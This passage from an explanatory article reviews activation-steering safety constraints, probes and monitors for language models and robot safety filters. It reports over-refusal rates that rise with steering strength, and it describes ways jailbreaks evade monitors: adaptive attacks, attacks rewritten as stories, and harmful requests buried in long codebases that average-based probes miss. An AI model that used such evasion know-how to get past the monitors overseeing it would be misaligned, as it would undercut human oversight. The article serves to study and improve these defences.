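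The correction comes from control barrier functions, the method that lets a robot approach a boundary only in ever smaller steps. Consider a single barrier b. Let u₀ = h_t − h_(t−1) be the change in the activations from the previous token to the present one. If b(h_t) is negative, the program looks for the change u closest to u₀ that satisfies

∇b(h_t) · u + α b(h_t) ≥ 0

and replaces h_t with h_(t−1) + u. The gradient ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest, and the steering strength α determines how fast b has to rise. The solution is a formula, so the program needs no repeated search:

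u = u₀ + c ∇b / ‖∇b‖², where c = max(0, −∇b · u₀ − α b)

Suppose b(h_t) is −2 and the latest token lowered b by 0.5. With α = 0.1, b must instead rise by 0.2 from its value at the previous token, so the program raises b by 0.7, to about −1.3, which is still in the unsafe region. With α = 1, b must rise by 2 from its previous value, so the program raises it by 2.5, to about 0.5. If the latest token had already raised b by enough, c would be zero and the program would leave the activations unchanged, even though they were in the unsafe region.

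With several barriers, the program first merges them into one:

B = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ b_k)

B is never higher than the lowest barrier, so every barrier is satisfied when B ≥ 0. A larger κ brings B closer to the lowest barrier. For barrier values of 0.1 and 0.5, B is 0.1 when κ is 100 but −0.41 when κ is 1, so at the lower κ the activation is classed as unsafe even though both barriers are positive. Such errors can reduce the model's performance. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, with α at 0.2, reducing κ from 100 to 1 lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 71% to 44%.

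A corrected token took 2.4 milliseconds of extra computation, compared with 191 for the polytope's 100 steps.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Tran and colleagues prove a theorem about this correction, assuming that the barriers are smooth and that, over a single token, the activations move as the straight-line change u describes. An activation with B ≥ 0 then stays in the learned safe region. If B is negative, the correction multiplies the size of the violation by at most e^(−α), a reduction of at least about 9.5% for α = 0.1 and about 1% for α = 0.01. The researchers state that a single correction may not bring the activation into the safe region.

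The theorem concerns B, so its guarantee applies to the text only if the barriers track harm, which the researchers don't expect in every case. Their training data cover a tiny part of what a model can write, and the layers after layer 20 can still turn an activation that the barriers classify as safe into a harmful sentence. The low rates of harmful output in their experiments are therefore test evidence and don't follow from the theorem, which at the mildest settings guarantees very little movement per token.

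### Harmful answers and lost abilities

Tran and colleagues tested four small open models, all released in 2024 or earlier. They used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with standard methods for getting models to comply with them. The HarmBench column below shows the average across nine attack methods, with a separate classifier judging whether each answer was harmful. The other columns show results on XSTest, which measures over-refusal with 250 harmless questions, MMLU, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Each cell gives the percentages without and with BarrierSteer.

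| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless questions refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

Harmful answers almost disappeared, and most of the other scores barely moved. The exception was mathematics on Qwen2-1.5B, where BarrierSteer roughly halved the score. Even at a tenth of the strength used here, the score was only 13%. The Safety Polytope similarly lowered this model's score, to 12.6%.

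The paper's main text gives a steering strength of 0.01 for all these results, but the figures for the three larger models match its detailed results for 0.1. The difference matters for Ministral-8B, where 8.6% of answers were still harmful at 0.01.

### A more accurate classifier that steers worse

Chen and colleagues also trained a plain neural network, with about as many parameters as the polytope, to separate safe activations from unsafe ones, then used it for steering with the same procedure. The table compares its results with the polytope's. The rates of harmful answers are averages over the eight attack methods that don't adapt to the defence.

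| Model | Accuracy: plain classifier | Accuracy: polytope | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, plain classifier | Harmful, polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 97.3% | 91.2% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 0.05% |
| Ministral-8B | 92.9% | 90.8% | 50.2% | 43.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 87.6% | 84.0% | 18.5% | 5.9% | 0.8% |

The plain classifier was more accurate on all three models but less effective for steering. Steering with it barely helped on Llama2-7B. On Ministral-8B, steering towards the classifier's safe class raised the rate of harmful answers from 48% to 74% for one attack method, AutoPrompt.

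A classifier's accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each test activation falls, but steering also depends on the direction of the correction and on what the model writes from the new activation, which may be unlike any the model produces by itself. A search for the nearest point that a classifier classifies as safe can end at a point the classifier gets wrong. This would explain the results, although Chen and colleagues did not test it directly. The robot filters had a related problem, because a margin trained only to separate two labels gave little guidance on how to move.

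Tran and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they kept the detector fixed and changed only the correction. On Gemma-2-9B, they used BarrierSteer's barriers to decide when to intervene, then applied one of two standard corrections whose direction is the same in every context. Harmful answers fell from 19.5% to 18.2% with one and 12.5% with the other, compared with zero when they used BarrierSteer's own correction.

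The polytope's flat sides don't fully explain its success either. On Ministral-8B, an average of 51.5% of answers across seven attack methods were harmful when the polytope was used without the concept encoder, compared with 1.7% when the encoder was included. On Qwen2-1.5B, the encoder made no useful difference.

Later work has made the classifiers simpler. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) first learned a sparse description of the activations, then trained a separate polytope for each of 14 kinds of harm. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, two flat boundaries were enough for 12 of the 14 kinds, mostly with accuracy between 96% and 99%. The newer model may account for part of this result. On Qwen2-1.5B, the same method classified text about child abuse with 83% accuracy, while five randomly initialised boundaries reached 93%.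 Uehara and colleagues did not test steering, and the results on Llama2-7B are a reason not to assume that their accurate boundaries would steer well.

### Why the polytope's results differ between papers

The Safety Polytope looks much less effective in Tran and colleagues' tests than in the paper that introduced it. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful answers, first without the polytope and then with it.

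| Model | Chen and colleagues | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.0 → 0.05 | 6.1 → 6.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 50.2 → 1.7 | 51.2 → 23.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 18.5 → 0.8 | 23.9 → 5.4 |

Both teams used HarmBench but split it differently. Chen and colleagues took the three most effective attack methods for each model, trained on 80% of the attack prompts and tested on the other 20%. Two prompts can ask for the same harmful thing in different words, so a request in the test could also have appeared in training. Tran and colleagues split the requests themselves, training on 320 kinds of harmful behaviour and testing on 80 others. A constraint that mainly recognised particular requests would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

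Tran and colleagues give this explanation, and it is plausible, but other things also differed in the comparison. They trained on all nine of their attack methods instead of three, included one method that is missing from the other average, and used larger training batches. They were also running a competitor's method. When they varied the strength of the polytope's correction on Gemma-2-9B, the rate of harmful answers stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%, so a badly chosen strength is unlikely to be the cause for that model. An experiment that changed only the division of the data would settle the question.

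The held-out behaviours are the more useful test for a developer, because real users will ask for things that aren't in the training set. Even so, the test is fairly lenient, because the 80 held-out behaviours come from the same collection as the 320 training behaviours, and the same attack methods produced the prompts. The same classifier also supplied the training labels and judged the final answers, so any harm it fails to detect would be missing from both the labels and the test results.

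Chen and colleagues also report that under many attacks, especially on Ministral-8B, steering could produce "semantically incoherent outputs". Gibberish isn't harmful, so it lowers the rate of harmful answers, but a user would not call it a safe reply. The problem didn't show up in the model's MMLU score, which was 63.4% without steering and 63.3% with it.

### The cost of stronger steering

Tran and colleagues varied the steering strength α on Qwen2-1.5B and left the barriers unchanged:

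| α | Harmful answers | Harmless questions refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 28% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 29% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 60% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 70% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 77% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

At full strength, the constraint removed the last 0.2 percentage points of harmful answers, but the model also refused about three-quarters of the harmless questions, and its MMLU score was closer to the 25% expected from random guessing than to its original 56%. Greater strength helped mainly against attacks that adapt to the defence, reducing their success rate from 57% to 3%.

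The barriers alone determine which activations count as unsafe, while the strength α sets how far the program moves an activation once a barrier is negative. The rise in refusals therefore suggests that the barriers already misclassified many harmless questions as unsafe at the mildest setting, where the corrections were too small to change the answers.

Chen and colleagues also used the polytope as a switch that made Ministral-8B write "Sorry" whenever an activation left the safe region. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, although steering with the polytope had hardly changed it. Activations on ordinary exam questions were evidently leaving the safe region. A low refusal rate under steering is therefore poor evidence that the learned boundary is in the right place. Counting how often the constraint intervenes on harmless text would be a more direct check.

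To test BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues trained 14 separate barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, one for each kind of harm in a dataset called WildGuardMix. Without steering, 22.8% of answers were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average across all 14 kinds, and even the barrier trained only on copyright reduced it to 5.7%. All 14 together reduced it to 0.9%, compared with 2.9% for linear probes combined in the same way.

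These barriers may have learned something common to many kinds of harm. But the team ran the test with κ = 0.01 and α = 1, the strength that did so much damage in the table above. With 14 barriers, an activation on every boundary has a combined value B of −ln(14)/0.01, or about −264. That value is far inside the unsafe region, so any correction is likely to be very large. The published results for this test report only the rate of harmful answers, not refusals or general ability.

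The side effects of raising the constraint strength, α, also varied between models, so a value that suits one may not suit another. On Gemma-2-9B, raising α from 0.001 to 1 left over-refusal almost unchanged, at 33% and 34%, while MMLU fell from 72% to 65%. On Ministral-8B, over-refusal rose from 21% to 68% when α went from 0.1 to 0.2, and repeated training runs gave very different results.

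## What the labels and sensors leave out

If a harm leaves no trace in the sensor's data, more training on the same data won't make a safety constraint reliable. If the labels omit the harm, the problem is harder to notice, because the test labels usually omit it too. To study missing sensor information, Kim and colleagues compared a safety filter that had only a colour camera with one that also had a second sensor, in one simulation and two experiments with a real robot arm.

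### A vehicle that stays on the hot plate

In the simulation, a small vehicle drives on a surface with a hot disc in the middle. The vehicle's heat is a number between 0 and 1. It rises while the vehicle is on the disc and falls twice as fast once the vehicle leaves. The vehicle fails if its heat exceeds 0.8. An infrared image shows the heat as brightness, but a colour image doesn't show it while the vehicle is on the disc. If the vehicle has overheated, it looks burnt in the colour image after it drives off, even once it has cooled.

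The researchers recorded 4,000 drives with random steering and acceleration and used them to train two latent safety filters, one with colour images only and one with both colour and infrared images. The simulator supplied the true heat for the labels, so they were correct for both filters. In the test, a cool vehicle started at rest on the disc. The filter with infrared images drove it off before it overheated, while the colour-only filter kept it on the disc, where it overheated.

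That behaviour makes sense in the latent space, because cool and overheated vehicles look the same on the disc and the classifier could not tell them apart. It could recognise an overheated vehicle only once the vehicle had left the disc and looked burnt. Driving off might therefore lead to a failure the classifier could recognise, while staying put never would, so the safety policy kept the vehicle on the disc and let it overheat.

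This was hard to predict from the classification scores. When predicting 16 steps ahead, both world models wrongly classified 1.2% of all cases as safe. The F1 score for detecting the "safe" class was 0.927 for the model using colour images and 0.967 for the model using both kinds of image.

### Why the arm left the wax on the hotplate

A real arm faces the same problem in the wax experiment. The colour-only filter lifted the pan off the hotplate in 3 of 20 trials (95% confidence interval 4% to 39%), while the filter that also had an infrared camera lifted it in all 20 (80% to 100%). A trial ended when the arm lifted the pan safely or when the filter's own margin function turned negative. The lift rate therefore measures whether the filter found the action that would save the wax, and only indirectly how hot the wax became.

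The colour-only filter's predictions look much better than its behaviour. The table compares the outcomes the two world models predicted 16 steps ahead with what happened in the recordings.

| | Colour camera | Colour and infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, predicted safe | 75.1% | 89.6% |
| Unsafe, predicted safe: false safe | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Safe, predicted unsafe: false unsafe | 14.9% | 0.4% |
| Unsafe, predicted unsafe | 8.3% | 8.0% |
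| F1, with "safe" as the class to detect | 0.899 | 0.986 |
| F1, with "unsafe" as the class to detect | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The colour-only model missed slightly fewer failures than the model with infrared, so missed failures alone give no reason to add the infrared camera. Almost all of the colour-only model's errors were false alarms, which engineers usually treat as less serious. Here they were serious, because some of them concerned the rescue. In one recording, the arm lifts the pan and the wax stays safe, but the colour-only model predicts a failure. In 90% of the cases where the two models disagreed, the colour-only model predicted a failure and the outcome was safe.

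If the model predicts that lifting the pan will end in failure, the safety policy gains nothing by choosing lifting over waiting. The filter may correctly classify the situation as dangerous and still choose the wrong action. A false alarm from a monitor wastes someone's time, but a filter must also choose an escape, so wrongly predicting that the escape route is unsafe can cause the failure.

### How much an image contains

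Kim and colleagues wanted to find such gaps before putting a filter on a robot. Their first test uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the label, safe or unsafe, and X the image. The uncertainty about Y before anyone sees the image is its entropy, measured in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that the image removes:

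I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone has seen the image. Dividing I(Y;X) by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty about Y that images remove on average. This share is 0 if the images contain no information about safety and 1 if they determine it completely.

In an invented set of 1,000 images of wax, 200 are failures because the wax is too hot. The uncertainty about whether an image shows a failure, H(Y), is 0.72 bits. The wax looks glossy in 100 images, including 90 failures, and dull in the other 900, including 110 failures. A classifier that flags every glossy image is right about 880 images, or 88%. But the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits for a glossy image and 0.54 bits for a dull one, which averages 0.53 bits across the set. Knowing whether the wax looks glossy or dull therefore removes only 0.19 bits, or 27% of the original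 uncertainty.

The classifier's weakness also shows in its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on unsafe cases and its accuracy on safe cases. It catches 90 of the 200 unsafe cases (45%) and passes 790 of the 800 safe cases (99%), so its balanced accuracy is 72%, compared with 50% for a classifier that ignored the image.

Nobody can count real images this way, because almost every image is unique. The researchers instead train a classifier Q to estimate the probability of each label and use a lower bound:

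I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) − H(P,Q)

H(P,Q) is the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log₂ of the probability that Q assigned to the correct label. It equals H(Y|X) if Q's probabilities are correct, and is larger if they are not. Suppose Q assigns every glossy image a 50% chance of failure instead of the correct 90%, and assigns the correct probability to every dull one. The cross-entropy rises from 0.53 to 0.58 bits, and the bound falls from 27% to 19% of H(Y), even though the images are the same.

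The table gives the results for the simulated vehicle and the wax. Its first column of figures is the bound as a share of H(Y).

| Input | Mutual information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, colour | 0.182 | 0.864 | 0.738 |
| Vehicle, infrared | 0.909 | 0.982 | 0.966 |
| Vehicle, both | 0.903 | 0.981 | 0.976 |
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.87 | 0.626 |

A colour camera works less well for the wax than its 87% accuracy suggests. Its balanced accuracy is only 63%, and the colour image removes about a fifth of the uncertainty. Balanced accuracy shows most of the same shortfall as mutual information and is easier to compute. Mutual information also uses the classifier's probabilities, so it can register information too weak to change a classification.

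For the vehicle, the bound is slightly lower with both kinds of image together than with infrared alone. Adding a second image cannot remove information, so the difference must come from the trained classifiers. A low value can therefore mean either that the image lacks the information or that the classifier failed to extract it. A high value on fresh data is stronger evidence, because the bound tends to understate what the image contains.

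### What training with infrared images fixed

An infrared camera on every robot would solve the wax problem, but Kim and colleagues also tried a cheaper remedy. They trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from its latent state, so the robot didn't need an infrared camera when in use.

With this change, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, and the F1 score of its predictions rose from 0.899 to 0.943. Lifting the pan reduces the danger at any temperature, so a model can learn that lifting helps without knowing how hot the wax is now. The researchers could not determine whether the improvement came from a better latent state or from better predictions of how that state changes.

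The timing of the interventions remained poor. The researchers recorded the brightness of the infrared image when each filter intervened. A higher value means hotter wax, and the second figure in each cell is the standard deviation.

| World model | Lifted the pan | Brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
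| Colour, trained to reconstruct infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The filter with both cameras consistently intervened when the wax was close to the limit. The filter trained to reconstruct infrared images usually intervened earlier, at temperatures that varied almost three times as much. Its encoder's mutual information with the safety label was only 0.15, about as low as before. Training can teach a model what lifting the pan does, but it can't add temperature information to a colour image. As a result, the pan usually leaves the heat too soon, and the filter would be useless to a cook who needed the wax to reach 70°C.

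### A bottle that may be empty

In the second experiment on the arm, a colour camera can detect the failure only after it happens. The arm tilts an opaque bottle that may contain rice. Spilling more than five grains onto the table, in the camera's view, counts as a failure. Before the spill, a full bottle and an empty one look alike. A touch sensor gives the second filter some information about the contents.

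Kim and colleagues call this a *prediction gap*. They use *estimation gap* for cases like the wax, where the sensor doesn't show whether the present state is safe. Measuring only information about the present label would miss the rice problem, so their second test checks predictions of future labels. Averaging over many easy cases can make even this test look reassuring. The F1 score was 0.988 with colour images alone and 0.991 with touch added.

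The researchers caused 50 spills by tilting a full bottle. The colour-only model gave many of these motions a low probability of spilling. The researchers then used conformal prediction on these spills to set each filter's threshold, aiming to let through no more than about 12% of future spills. To meet that target, the colour-only filter had to stop any motion with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could use a threshold of 24%.

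In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each filter let the arm spill rice 7 times (14%), close to the target rate. In 50 trials with an empty bottle, where tilting was harmless, the colour-only filter allowed the motion 18% of the time and the filter with touch allowed it 60% of the time. Calibration had made the two filters about equally safe, but without touch data, the colour-only filter reached that level by blocking most of the harmless motions.

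### Labels with the same blind spot

The wax experiment could expose the colour camera's weakness because the researchers used infrared brightness, rather than the colour images, to decide which recordings were failures. Labels made by eye from the colour images would have missed much of the overheating. A classifier trained on those labels could have missed it too and still scored well on a test set labelled the same way.

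Many robot labels come from the same image the classifier sees. The rice labels depend on visible grains, and the labels for the bag of sweets came from a person who watched the recordings. This works for spills, because the visible mess is the harm, but it would not work for a cup hot enough to scald or a part with a crack inside. To label those, a developer needs a thermometer, an X-ray or a later inspection, even if the robot never carries the instrument.

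Labels for text are often less precise about where the harm is. In the training data for BarrierSteer, which moves activations towards a learned safe region, Tran and colleagues give every token the label of the whole response. A harmful answer of 300 tokens therefore adds 300 unsafe examples to the training set, even if its first 50 tokens are ordinary background. The labels on those 50 tokens may still be correct, because the activations at each token also carry information about the request and the text so far, and may already differ from those in a harmless answer. But the labels don't mark where the harm begins, so they can't be used to test whether the barriers find that point.

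Labels on finished answers are also imperfect measures of harm. Tran and colleagues rely on the HarmBench classifier, a language model trained to recognise harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared this classifier and three other automated judges with human labels, using attack outputs that another judge had already flagged. Their accuracy was close to chance. This sample excluded easy refusals, so accuracy on all outputs would be higher. The human labels recorded whether the model had complied with a harmful request, and an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice.

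### The same answer for different people

The information a language model lacks is often about the person reading its answer. Advice to fast for a day poses little risk to most healthy adults but a serious risk to someone with an eating disorder. If the text doesn't mention the disorder, a constraint on the model's activations has to apply in the same way to both kinds of reader.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much safety ratings of health and personal finance advice change when the rater has information about the user. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions that anyone might ask. OpenAI's o3 then rated the answers' safety from 1 to 7, first without information about the user and then with a profile. Healthcare and finance professionals had written the profiles, which described people with low, medium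 or high vulnerability.

Answers rated without a user profile scored about 5, which the scale describes as safe. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe. For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed the same or rose. The rating without a profile corresponded to an imaginary average user. In a second study, the researchers included as many as five facts about the user in the question so that the models could adapt their answers. This did not fully close the gap, even when professionals chose the facts that mattered most for safety.

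In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) found a similar gap in real conversations. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their chat histories. For 5,657 health conversations, an earlier conversation contained relevant information about the user's health or circumstances. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the risk of each of these health conversations twice, once on its own and once with a profile built from the user's earlier conversations. About a quarter of those rated low-risk on their own were rated high-risk with the profile.

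The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, from 28–38% to 55–68%, depending on the country. It changed less for questions about symptoms, which looked dangerous from the start.

In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the user had usually told ChatGPT about the relevant condition, either in the same conversation or in an earlier one. A developer could therefore give a monitor some of the missing information, much as an engineer can add an infrared camera, but the system would have to keep and read more of the user's private history.

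Neither study shows how many people came to harm. Both rely on a model to judge risk, and that judge may become stricter about everything when it is given a list of someone's illnesses. Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate their judge against human ratings. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, one researcher read 128 of the conversations that the judge had flagged without a profile and found a concrete problem in each. That check can reveal false alarms, but not any dangerous answers that the judge missed.

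### Whether experts agree on the labels

A developer who doubts automated judges might pay experts to label the data. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses to invented mental-health messages. After practising with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated each response on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm.

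Agreement among the raters was poor. The researchers measured it with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. The eight factors scored between 0.09 and 0.30, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. The scores may be low partly because the responses were similar in quality, which leaves little real variation to detect. On a five-point scale, the ratings differed from their average by about 0.6 points for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for those about attention disorders.

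But the psychiatrists also applied different standards, which more practice might not have changed. For example, they rated whether each response was clear about the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI. A second psychiatrist thought it was enough for a response to suggest seeing a professional. The second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. A reward model trained on the average of those two scores, a 3, would learn a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

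Experts can agree much better on narrower questions. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes an automated safety test for mental-health chatbots, whose developers narrowed its rubric and arranged it as a sequence of questions. Clinicians who used the rubric on the same simulated conversations had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which tests the same system, GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. The rubric covers specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot confirms the risk and guides the user to human care. These figures are not directly comparable with the intraclass correlations, but they are evidence that experts can sometimes supply consistent safety labels.

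Percent agreement can also overstate how closely a model's judgments match those of experts. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on 100 simulated counselling dialogues with those of two experts. They agreed in 78% to 87% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. With 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.35, for example, chance alone would produce agreement in about 69% of cases.

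Labels are also less reliable for some subjects than for others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found model judges better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. A constraint trained on a judge's labels may therefore be unreliable for investment advice even if it is reliable for threats and accurate on average. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), model judges broadly followed human ratings of 1,000 conversations but tended to give higher scores. A fixed threshold would therefore pass more answers if applied to the judges' scores than to the human ratings.

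Even perfect agreement on labels would show only that people read the text the same way. The psychiatrist with the strictest standard pointed out that risk depends on users' circumstances, including "what they're actually going to do next, what they have access to". To learn whether a label predicts harm, someone has to observe what people do with the answers.

### A trial that measured what people did

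In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could help a beginner produce a virus, a danger that AI developers take very seriously. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

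Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The final product was a common laboratory virus that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

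Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters had overestimated both rates, predicting 27% with AI and 12% without.

The trial had too few successes to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and a large increase. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

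Other measures suggest that the models gave some help:

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in cell growth was statistically significant only among those who attended regularly. More participants with AI reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

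The chat logs partly explain why the models helped so little. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and a beginner could not easily spot these errors. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

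Someone labelling these conversations for compliance would mark a detailed but incorrect answer about virus production as harmful, and a probe trained on such labels might do the same. The trial instead measured whether access to the models changed what people achieved, and it found no clear change for the complete process. Dangerous-looking content, access to that content and a dangerous result are different things, so a constraint trained to detect such content can match its labels accurately even when nobody knows how well it predicts dangerous results.

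Developers still have reason to block such requests. The trial estimated an average effect among beginners, mostly undergraduates, and the danger may come from a few people with more skill or persistence. When a single success could be catastrophic, even a 1.4-fold increase would matter. The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. It tested models from mid-2025, so its estimates don't carry over to the stronger models released since.

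## Whether the learned boundary follows harm or a cue that goes with it

A probe can learn the wrong feature even when its labels are correct and the activations contain all the information it needs. Training favours any feature that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, whether or not that feature is related to harm. If the harmful examples are all questions that begin "How do I" and the harmless ones are all requests for poems and summaries, a probe can tell them apart by format alone.

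### How training comes to favour the cue

Suppose a model computes only two activations per prompt. The first, h₁, is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. The second, h₂, is 3 for a "How do I" question and −3 for anything else. In the training data, the harmful prompts are exactly the "How do I" questions. A linear probe computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ and flags the prompt if the total is positive. One common training method, the support vector machine, finds the smallest weights (the lowest w₁² + w₂²) that give every harmful example a total of at least 1 and every harmless one a total of at most −1. Here those weights are w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3.

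| Prompt | h₁, h₂ | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful "How do I" question | 1, 3 | 1.0 | Flagged, correctly |
| Harmless request in another format | −1, −3 | −1.0 | Passed, correctly |
| Harmless "How do I" question | −1, 3 | 0.8 | Flagged, wrongly |
| Harmful request in another format | 1, −3 | −0.8 | Passed, wrongly |

This probe scores 100% on test prompts like the training data and 0% on the other two kinds, even though h₁ identifies harm perfectly. Format gets the larger weight because its signal is stronger. Adding harmless "How do I" questions to the training data changes the weights to 1 for h₁ and 0 for format, and the probe then classifies all four kinds correctly.

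### Near-perfect accuracy that disappears on new prompts

Real probes can fail in much the same way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's activations in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two collections of dangerous questions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but they detected 0% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. Probes trained on the largest models did no better than those trained on the smallest.

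To look for the cue, the team tested a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to any model's activations. It usually scored above 95% on the original kind of test, so a probe's near-perfect score on that test is no evidence that it uses anything deeper than wording. The team then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts to keep the grammar but remove the danger. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these prompts, classifying only 8% to 37% correctly. They also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

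When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless rewrites in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. This suggests that phrasing had caused the probes to flag the rewrites as harmful, but it doesn't show that the probes could distinguish harmless text from harmful text. Similar probes had labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, including harmful ones, and a probe that does this will also label harmless paraphrases correctly. Wang and colleagues also report only accuracy at a fixed threshold. A probe that misses every HarmBench prompt may still score those prompts higher than harmless ones, and a different threshold would then recover some of the lost accuracy.

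When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models recognised at least 96.5% of the harmful ones, so they can evidently make the distinction. But a direct question also changes the activations, so this result doesn't prove that the activations used by the probes already contained the answer.

### Attackers and defenders who use the same words

Kramár and colleagues needed their Gemini probes to distinguish requests such as "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" from questions about how a past break-in worked or whether some code is vulnerable. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short examples of both kinds. The main training set contained only short examples, about 3,200 of them.

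The team made the long test prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by placing an attack request before, after or among whole codebases. A probe that averages over all tokens is almost certain to miss such a request. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in an attack scores 10 and each of the 900,000 tokens of code scores −1. The average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the attack.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short defensive questions flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
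|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest tokens only when in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
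| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 20.7% |

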